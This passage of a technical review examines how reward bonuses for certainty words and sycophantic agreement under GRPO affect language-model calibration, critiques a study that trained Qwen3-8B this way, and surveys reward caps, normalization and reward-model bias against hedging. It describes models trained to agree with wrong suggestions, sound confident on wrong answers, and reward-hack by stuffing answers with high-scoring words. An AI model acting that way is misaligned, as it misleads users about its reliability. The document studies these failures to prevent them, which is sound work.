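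It is also unclear how well the GRPO training worked, because Sahoo does not report how often the model agreed with wrong suggestions or used certainty words afterwards. The paper instead cites a rise in the training loss from 0.00007 to 0.016 as confirmation that the model's behavior shifted. However, GRPO loss normally starts at zero and increases during training, according to a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The normalized rewards average out to zero, so the loss is mostly the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.1, a loss of 0.016 suggests a KL divergence of about 0.16 per token. The model had changed, but the loss can't show whether it moved towards agreement, certainty words or something else. A textbook chapter from Manning likewise treats GRPO loss as mainly a sanity check, to read alongside rewards and other measures.

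Sahoo attributes the small effect partly to the model's resistance to agreeing. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. That sample is too small to estimate a rate, since the result is compatible with anything from about 9% to 99%. But Qwen3-8B can learn to agree. A blogger, jnk234, fine-tuned it directly on sycophantic answers and measured that its sycophancy score rose from 0.256 to 0.467.

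### Recalibration after training

Sahoo also used matrix scaling to try to correct each model's confidence after training. This method takes the logarithms of the four option probabilities, multiplies them by a 4 × 4 matrix, adds a constant to each and converts the results back into probabilities. Sahoo fitted the 20 parameters on 200 questions and tested the correction on the other 800. The size of the correction is the distance between the fitted matrix and one that would leave the probabilities unchanged.

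| Model | ECE after correction | Reduction in ECE | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 40% | 0.84 |
| Neutral | 0.037 | 64% | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 0.042 | 61% | 0.94 |

The paper's main text says the GRPO model needed the largest correction, but its appendix reports a larger one for the neutral model (1.05, against 0.94 for the GRPO model).

Sahoo also reads the GRPO model's remaining error, 0.042 against the neutral model's 0.037, as lasting damage from the reward. That is hard to accept because the base model, which had no sycophantic training, ended with the largest error of the three. Sahoo repeated the correction with seven different amounts of calibration data, and the GRPO model's error was above the neutral model's in six of them. Those comparisons use the same two models and the same 1,000 questions, so they are not independent. The exception was the smallest calibration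 set, which had 50 questions for 20 parameters. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, warn that matrix scaling can overfit badly unless its parameters are restrained.

### Why the design cannot isolate certainty words

The largest limitation is that the training rewarded words in written answers, while the test measured only the probabilities of letters. The GRPO model could have put "definitely" in every written answer without any change in its MMLU results. Words and probabilities can even move in opposite directions. When *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted *certainly* into statements given to two instruction-tuned Gemma models, the models' internal overconfidence fell.

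Some kinds of training change letter probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that preference training made models overconfident on multiple-choice questions, because they put nearly all their probability on one option. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the calibration error of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. Sahoo's result is therefore weak evidence that this training had little effect on internal confidence, and it provides no evidence about stated confidence.

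Sahoo's readout may also have captured the models' knowledge poorly. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 79.5% on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the benchmark, when it answered without a separate thinking stage. Sahoo's base model scored 55.6%. The five subjects may be harder than average, but a gap of about 24 points is large enough to need an explanation.

Even a clear rise in ECE would not have shown that the certainty words caused it, because no model was trained with the word reward alone or the agreement reward alone. Seven of the 11 certainty terms are also agreement terms, so the agreement reward would have encouraged most of the list by itself. The neutral model is not a close control either, because it learned from correct answers by a different method and its batch size implies only about 94 updates, compared with 750 for the GRPO model.

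Sahoo trained each version once, with one random seed. The intervals in the results include uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

### A better test

No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. A June report, SOVEREIGN Research Kernel's *Direct Preference Optimization and Uncertainty Calibration on GLUE Benchmark* (2026), repeats Sahoo's abstract, but it is a machine-written synthesis of existing papers with no new experiment.

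A better test would train four models with GRPO on the same prompts and vary one reward at a time:

| Model | Reward for agreeing | Word bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Neutral words |
| Certainty only | No | Certainty words |
| Agreement only | Yes | Neutral words |
| Both | Yes | Certainty words |

The neutral words, such as "also" and "here", give the control something to learn, so it goes through the same kind of training. Comparing "certainty only" with the control gives the effect of the certainty bonus alone. Comparing "both" with "agreement only" shows whether the effect changes when the model is also learning to agree. Carneiro's Stanford student project, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, used a similar approach on a smaller scale, with several seeds and two GRPO rewards that differed in a single term.

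The two rewards must not share words. The only terms of Sahoo's that don't overlap are "certainly", "definitely", "sure" and "no doubt". A judge that reads the whole answer should decide whether the model agreed, so that "the correct answer is Edgar Degas" no longer counts as agreement.

The test also needs caps that change how many certainty terms earn points. With 0.1 points for each of the four terms, caps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would reward one, two or all four. The trainer should not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, because that could hide the differences between caps. The test also needs to account for Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which is on by default, as NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* notes. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model could run out of space before it reaches its answer.

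Stated confidence should be the main outcome, as it was in Leng and colleagues' study of models after RLHF. The trained models would answer new questions in their own words and rate their confidence as a number. The most direct measure of harm is the share of wrong answers that contain a certainty word. Counting certainty words that were not rewarded, such as "undoubtedly", would show whether the model learned only the rewarded words or a more confident style in general. Letter probabilities can stay as a secondary measure.

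Each question should appear once on its own and once with a wrong suggestion. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni use this pairing in PARROT, a test of how social pressure affects a model's accuracy and confidence. The wording of the suggestions should also vary in how confident the user sounds. The user in Sahoo's example prompt is "pretty sure", and *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* found that the user's confidence strongly influences the effect of sycophancy.

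Each model needs at least four training runs with different seeds. With three runs per model, a permutation test that compares two models using one result per run can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. With four runs per model, the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

The number of test questions needed depends on the outcome being measured. Sahoo suggests 5,000 to 10,000 for detecting an ECE difference of 0.006 with 80% power. The widths of Sahoo's intervals imply about 77,000 if the analysis treats the two models' results as independent. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, because many of the same questions are hard for both. Changes in wording are much easier to detect, and about 700 wrong answers from each model would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share that contain a certainty word.

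## Choosing a cap and knowing what it limits

A cap is an upper limit on how much an auxiliary reward can add to one answer's score. Sahoo capped the bonus for certainty words at 0.5 so that it could not dominate the main reward. A cap of that size keeps the bonus from changing which answers score highest, but it limits the spread of confident wording only if it is small compared with the KL coefficient. Under GRPO's usual normalization, the cap sometimes has no limiting effect.

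### Keeping the main reward's order

Suppose one answer's main reward is at least $g$ higher than another's, and the bonus lies between 0 and a cap $C$. In the worst case, the lower answer gets the whole bonus and the higher one gets none, which leaves the higher answer ahead by at least $g - C$. A cap smaller than the smallest gap between levels of the main reward therefore keeps that reward's order.

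In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the main reward had levels of +1, +0.2 and −1, so a cap of 0.5 is smaller than the gaps between them (0.8 and 1.2). However, seven of the 11 certainty terms also counted as agreement. Adding "yes" could therefore raise the main reward from 0.2 to 1, and the cap did not apply to that 0.8-point increase.

If a reward also deducts points for hedges, the range from the largest deduction to the largest bonus has to fit inside the gap. A bonus of up to 0.5 and a deduction of up to 0.5 span a full point, which is more than the gap of 0.8. If there are several auxiliary rewards, their ranges add up.

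The rule gives no guarantee when the main reward is a reward model's score, because such scores have no smallest gap. Two answers might score 2.30 and 2.31, and any bonus above 0.01 could reverse their order. The developer then has to decide how large a difference in score must be before the bonus should not be able to reverse it.

If the main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, capping the confidence bonus below 1 ensures that a correct answer always outscores a wrong one in the same group. But among answers with the same content, the most confidently worded one still earns the most, however small the bonus is.

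Even the protection of content has a limit, because training follows average rewards. Suppose a model can either reason carefully and hedge, which gets 60% of answers right, or answer quickly and confidently, which gets 45% right. If a correct answer earns 1 and confident wording adds 0.2, the careful habit averages 0.60 and the quick one 0.65. A bonus of $b$ can outweigh an accuracy loss of up to $100b$ percentage points until the model learns to word its careful answers confidently, which raises their average reward to 0.80.

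Tan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of a different auxiliary reward, the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If the Brier score has more weight than correctness, a model can earn more reward by deliberately answering some questions wrongly with low confidence.

### How far a bonus shifts the wording

The KL penalty is what holds back a bonus for wording, so the two have to be compared. For one prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ its reward. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximizes

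$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same objective for RLHF, together with a limit on a second signal. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has to equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every answer at the optimum:

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

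Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Now take two versions of one answer, "It definitely opened in 1869" and "It probably opened in 1869". Both earn the same for correctness, and the first also earns a bonus $b$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$ and the correctness reward:

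$$\frac{\pi(\text{definitely})}{\pi(\text{probably})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{definitely})}{\pi_0(\text{probably})}\times e^{b/\beta}.$$

The bonus thus multiplies the odds of confident wording by $e^{b/\beta}$. Whether the answer is right makes no difference.

This can be applied to the earlier example of 100 answers, in which 18 of the 58 right answers and 2 of the 42 wrong ones were confident. We assume that every right answer starts with the same odds of confident wording, 18 to 40, and every wrong answer with odds of 2 to 40. The content of the answers stays fixed, and readers take confident wording to mean 90% and hedged wording to mean 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum looks like this:

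| Bonus $b$ | Odds multiplied by | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 32 | 5 | 86% | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45 | 11 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 57 | 37 | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A bonus of 0.1 lowers the accuracy of confident answers only slightly, while a bonus of 0.5 lowers it to nearly 58%, the accuracy across all answers. Both bonuses satisfy the ranking rule when correctness is worth 1 point.

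The AUROC column rises and then falls as the bonus grows. Right answers started with higher odds of confident wording, so a moderate bonus makes many of them confident while most wrong answers stay hedged. The wording then separates right from wrong better, but readers who interpret it as they did before are misled more often. A developer who tracked only AUROC would mistake a bonus of 0.2 for an improvement.

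The bonus's effect depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $\beta$. At the coefficient of 0.04 that Yamani gives for the original GRPO work, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds of confident wording by about 12 instead of 2.7, and the accuracy of confident answers falls to 76%. Without a KL penalty, any positive bonus makes all answers confident if training continues long enough. The formula describes where training ends up, and a short run may stop well before that point.

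### When the main reward ties

The derivation assumes that the trainer uses the rewards unchanged. GRPO instead normalizes them into scores called advantages, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo a cap.

Suppose all four answers in a group get −1 from Sahoo's main reward and contain zero, one, two and three certainty terms. Their bonuses are 0, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27. The mean bonus is 0.135 and the standard deviation is about 0.101, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If every bonus is ten times smaller, so is the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. Trainers often add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only when the bonuses are about as small as the constant.

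If the answer without certainty terms instead earns +1 for agreeing, the standard deviation rises to about 0.79. Each extra term then adds about 0.11 to an answer's advantage, about an eighth of the 0.89 it adds in the group where the main reward ties.

Ties, where all sampled answers are right or all are wrong, are most common on very hard and very easy questions. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, eight independent samples have a 66% chance of all being wrong. At 50%, the chance that all eight are right or all are wrong is under 1%. When correctness is the only reward, tied groups produce no update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, in GRPO training with groups of eight, easy prompts contributed on an average of 5.26 steps per run and a harder set on 2.14. With a certainty bonus, tied groups would produce updates based only on wording, many of them on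 questions where every sampled answer is wrong.

Groups that are not tied have a milder version of the problem. If a fraction $p$ of answers is right, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 correctness reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by it gives an improvement on a question a weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

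The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ and 10 at $p = 0.01$. A bonus much smaller than the correctness reward is multiplied by roughly the same weight, so it counts for more on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the standard deviation can also shrink when two rewards offset each other. If the right answers in a group are hedged and the wrong ones earn a confidence bonus of 0.9, their totals are 1 and 0.9. Normalization enlarges this gap of 0.1 to the size of a full point, along with any noise in the rewards.

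### Overconfidence from normalization alone

Dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence even when the reward favors honest confidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

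Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". A minimal model learned to choose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory experiment. They compared GRPO with PPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and RLOO. RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group and also omits the division.

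| Method | ECE, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, the model trained with GRPO predicted 0.99 for categories with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for those below. These extreme predictions barely affect accuracy, which depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 0.5, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would have missed them. AUROC did fall, from 0.82 to 0.75 in the simulation and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene data.

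Suppose the true rate is 0.7 and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the outcome is "yes", 0.9 earns 0.25 more than 0.7. If it is "no", 0.9 earns 1.10 less. On average, 0.9 earns 0.15 less, so the raw reward discourages it. But after division by the standard deviation, the higher-scoring prediction gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap was. The prediction of 0.9 gets +1 70% of the time, so it averages +0.4 and is now encouraged. The same arithmetic favors 0.99 over 0.9.

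Larger groups distort the reward less, but in the same direction. Bereket and Leskovec show that once predictions cluster above 0.5, rewards vary more when the outcome is "no", so GRPO divides the penalty for overconfidence by a larger number than the gain for being right. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train models on it.

The gene result comes from the end of a long training run. The GRPO model's validation score began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept a later checkpoint to see what the training converged to. An earlier checkpoint might have been less overconfident. Even so, the clean comparison with GRPO without division makes it clear that the division caused the overconfidence.

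Their experiments did not include a certainty bonus, and normalization damaged a reward that favored honesty. In the tied group, it magnifies a reward that never favored honesty. Dropping the division from normalization remedies both problems, and it also helps when models state uncertainty about their own answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to state such uncertainty and found that this change improved its measure of faithful uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

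### Changing the normalization

The table compares the options using the tied group of four. It shows the advantage of the answer with the largest bonus, first with bonuses of 0 to 0.27 and then with bonuses one tenth as large.

| Method | Full bonuses | Bonuses one tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.135 | 0.0135 |
| Separate normalization, bonus weighted 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
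| Bonus paid only if the main condition is met | 0 | 0 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that omits the division. A cap then works as intended, because a smaller bonus produces a proportionally smaller advantage. The model still learns only wording from tied groups, but these groups have little effect in a batch that also contains groups with both right and wrong answers.

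Removing the division by the standard deviation can stop the model from learning a secondary reward that the developer wants it to learn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a reward of −3 to 3 for correct calls and 0 or 1 for correct format. The model trained with standard GRPO used the correct format in 76% of test cases. Without the division, it did so in 0%, compared with 5% for the untrained model. A developer who only wants to keep a certainty bonus small may not mind if the model is slow to learn it, but the model could also learn other secondary rewards in the same run poorly.

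To preserve the differences in reward size that GRPO loses, Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately within the group, adding the results and then rescaling the total across the batch. Separate normalization raised average accuracy on their tool-calling task from 30.2% to 32.8%.

When a certainty bonus is normalized separately from correctness, a cap doesn't limit its influence in any group, tied or not. Normalization puts the bonus and correctness on the same scale before they are added, so a cap of 0.05 has the same effect as a cap of 0.5 unless it changes how many words earn points. The developer has to limit the bonus with a weight applied after normalization. In a group of four, no normalized value can exceed about 1.73, so a weight of 0.05 keeps the bonus's contribution below 0.09 before the batch-level step.

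The weight on a reward for confident wording may have to be very small. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to length being much easier to control than correctness, and adding a word like "definitely" is even easier than controlling length.

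### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalization, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Short wrong answers no longer earned the length reward, so the model used more tokens on problems that required them.

Under this condition, no answer gets a certainty bonus in a group where every answer is wrong, so the group produces no update. This removes the worst case of the tie problem. When every answer in a group is right, the answers still tie on correctness, and under standard GRPO the bonus still has its full influence.

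The condition does not penalize confident errors, and only such a penalty would give the model a reason to hedge answers that are probably wrong, so full confidence still has the highest expected reward. Inflation is weaker on these answers because a bonus of $b$ adds only $pb$ to the expected reward when the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If $p$ is all the information the model has about whether its answer is right, the bonus multiplies the odds of confident wording by $e^{pb/\beta}$. With $b$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is 90 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.5 when $p$ is 0.3. Confident wording therefore remains a better sign of a correct answer than it would under an unconditional bonus, but it still becomes more common on answers that are probably wrong.

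The developer's choice of condition also matters. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* describes a training method that gives its other rewards only if the answer is in the right format. An answer marked "sure" gets the confidence reward if at least half of the sampled answers share its meaning, and one marked "unsure" gets it if fewer do. The format condition guarantees that a program can read the confidence label, but a wrong answer marked "sure" still gets the confidence reward if most samples share its meaning.

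### Bounded rewards

Under a hard cap, the reward grows at the full rate up to the limit and then stops. A smooth alternative slows the growth gradually. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the smooth approach on the main reward. They subtracted the score of a reference answer from the reward model's score and passed the difference through the sigmoid function, which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1.

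Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO. When the reward was the raw score, the model's score kept rising while its answers got worse. After one pass through the data, its length-adjusted win rate against the model before this training was 0.1%, compared with 70.8% when the reward was bounded. In one of the failures they describe, the model filled incoherent text with words that the reward model scored highly. A model rewarded for confident wording could fill its answers with certainty words in the same way.

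A cap on a certainty bonus should be a fixed number. A lower fixed ceiling on the score improved the results, but clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean led to a win rate of 0%. The running mean rises as training raises the scores, so that limit would have risen too.

Bounding the reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, the win rate fell to 52% with the raw score and to about 62% with the bounded one, although the reward kept rising in both cases. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better. They attribute the difference to PPO's separate estimate of expected reward, which large rewards destabilize. GRPO has no such estimate. GRPO's normalization may be another reason. The sigmoid turns raw advantages of 6 and 7 points over the reference answer into 0.9975 and 0.9991, but if a group contains only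 these two values, normalization widens the gap again.

A bounded reward also limits some kinds of inflation better than others. It discourages a model from piling up certainty words, because the fifth adds little reward. But the first "definitely" still earns the most, because the reward curve is steep there, and that one word may be enough to mislead a reader.

### Limiting the average instead of each answer

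A cap applies to one answer at a time, so a model can still earn a small bonus on every answer. An older line of work limits the average across answers. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observed that each part of a combined reward is a useful guide only up to some level, which they call the proxy point. Increasing that part of the reward beyond this level makes the answers worse.

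They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. An average of other automatic measures stood in for human judgment. After finding the proxy points in preliminary runs, they gave each reward an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises when the average reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it, and it can fall below zero.

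The best version kept the model as close as possible to its original state while holding each reward at its target. Targets 10% lower or higher gave worse results. The version closest to an ordinary cap maximized the combined reward while keeping each part below its limit. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. All the versions need some access to the true measure of quality, because there is no other way to locate a proxy point.

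Later work keeps the general approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model built on a language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the now common form, in which training maximizes one primary objective and treats the others as constraints.

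For certainty words, a developer could limit the share of answers that contain one. This caps how often the words appear but doesn't control which answers contain them. In the 100-answer example, a limit of 37% would give the same result as a bonus of 0.1, with 32 right and 5 wrong answers worded confidently. Limiting the share of wrong answers that contain a certainty word would address the harm directly, but the developer would need questions with known answers throughout training. Sahoo sketches but does not test a similar constraint, which would keep ECE from rising more than a set amount above the original model's.

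### A procedure for setting the cap

These steps assume that the developer has already run the expected-reward check and still wants a bonus for confident wording.

1. Find the smallest gap between levels of the main reward. The combined range of all auxiliary rewards must be smaller. If the main reward is a continuous score, choose the smallest difference worth protecting and use that.
2. Decide how much the odds of confident wording may rise. For a factor of at most $F$, the cap must be no higher than $\beta \ln F$. If the odds may double, that is 0.07 at a KL coefficient of 0.1, and 0.0007 at the coefficient of 0.001 that Bereket and Leskovec used on the gene data.
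3. Take the smaller of the two limits. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the first step allows anything below 0.8 and the second allows 0.07, which is less than the 0.09 that a single certainty term earned.
4. Turn off division by the standard deviation. If the trainer cannot do this, pay the bonus only for correct answers, or normalize it separately and give it a small weight afterwards. The limit from the second step no longer holds exactly under either substitute.
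5. Run the reward on a few hundred groups of sampled answers before training. Count the groups in which the main reward ties and the bonus differs, and check the size of the advantages there.
6. During training, track the share of wrong answers that contain a certainty word, and compare it with a run that has no bonus. If the odds rise by more than the chosen factor, lower the cap or remove the bonus.

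## Checking raters and reward models for a bias against hedging

Raters who mark down expressions of doubt can pass this bias on to a reward model. Training on that model's scores then has the same effect as adding a bonus for confident wording, but without anyone having chosen the bonus's size. Developers can measure the bias before training by scoring the same answer worded with different levels of confidence.

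### How assertive wording affects raters

Crowdworkers overlook more errors in answers that sound assertive. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer sounded.

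Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, but they leave open which causes which. The correlation doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

The error marks are stronger evidence. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and misstatements of the prompt in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter.

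Factual errors also affected the overall quality ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn little about factual accuracy.

The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their wording. When one model was asked to sound uncertain about making sloe gin, it wrote that it knew little about it and explained ordinary gin instead. To isolate the effect of wording, a test has to keep the content fixed.

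### Why the pressure is mainly to drop hedges

A bias against hedging is different from a preference for words such as "definitely". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, each paired with the opening of a reply.

| Opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
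| With a certainty word or phrase, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| With a hedge, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

Removing a hedge raises the score by 5.89 points, but adding a certainty phrase to a plain opening lowers it by 3.21. Training on these scores would push a model towards plain statements. The replies stopped before the name of the city, so the test can't show whether the penalty for hedging depends on the answer being right.

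The human choices behind this reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. In its training datasets, certainty words appeared in 2.72% of the texts that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Raters thus had no preference for certainty words, but they chose hedged texts less often. Zhou and colleagues did not compare texts with the same content, so some of the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

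Their comparison of language models does not contradict this, though it may seem to at first. When a prompt asked for an expression of confidence, base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than certainty words, while the versions trained with RLHF used more certainty words. But such a prompt rules out plain statements, leaving only hedges and certainty words, and the reward model scored certainty words higher. Under an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt.

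In the GPT-3 family, a version fine-tuned on example answers but not trained with RLHF still hedged more often than it used certainty words. This suggests that preference training caused the change. The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, because its chat models went through both.

Removing a hedge from a wrong answer misleads readers far more than adding "definitely" to a plain one. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard question about capitals or look it up. The participants said they would rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with certainty words. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

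Overconfident answers can also keep doing harm after they stop. In a follow-up game, people who saw five confidently worded errors among the first 20 questions scored 86% on the questions where wording matched accuracy, compared with an average of 97% for people who saw no such errors.

Recent models hedge as little as one would expect if training discouraged it, though the evidence doesn't identify preference training as the cause. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and their wording separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, so a developer who counts only certainty words could miss most overconfident errors. The share of wrong answers without a hedge, 75.3% in this study, is a better measure.

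### How preference datasets differ

How raters judge hedging depends on the setting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict raters' choices, without starting from a list of hedges.

Their method converts the two answers in each pair into embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks its input into a few recurring features, then describes each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature from example pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in length stays the same.

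| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics. A developer who mixes such datasets may combine opposite preferences about confident wording.

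The table provides little evidence about factual questions, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. The HH-RLHF feature also combines hedging with dodging the question, and raters have good reason to dislike dodging. The results are correlations, but a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applied a similar method to six datasets, also lists a dislike of uncertainty among the preferences that could lead to bad behavior.

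Once developers know which feature of the answers biases the ratings, they can relabel the pairs where it decided the outcome. Movva and colleagues did this for a dislike of refusals in data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two answers. Relabeling improved safety on a reward-model benchmark by 37% without reducing general performance. They did not try relabeling for hedging, and Zhou and colleagues warn that swapping labels could introduce new biases.

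### How current reward models score hedged answers

The bias persists in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before right and wrong answers to four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions.

They argue that a reward model able to judge the question should rank the four versions in this order:

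$$R(\text{right}) \ge R(\text{right, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong}).$$

A hedge should therefore lower a right answer's score and raise a wrong answer's, but a hedged right answer should still score above any wrong one. None of the five models came close to ranking answers this way. On average, hedging the right answer made them 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong answer.

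| Reward model | Drop when the right answer is hedged (points) | Drop after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one less than half the time (46.3% of cases on MMLU and 26.5% on school mathematics). It also penalized hedges on wrong answers. On MMLU, it scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one in only 2.4% of cases.

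DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues tested, isn't a better choice just because its accuracy dropped less. It was already poor at recognizing right answers, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns that state into a score. The researchers averaged the hidden states for hedged answers, did the same for plain versions of those answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for hedging. The correction removes some or all of a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

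$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

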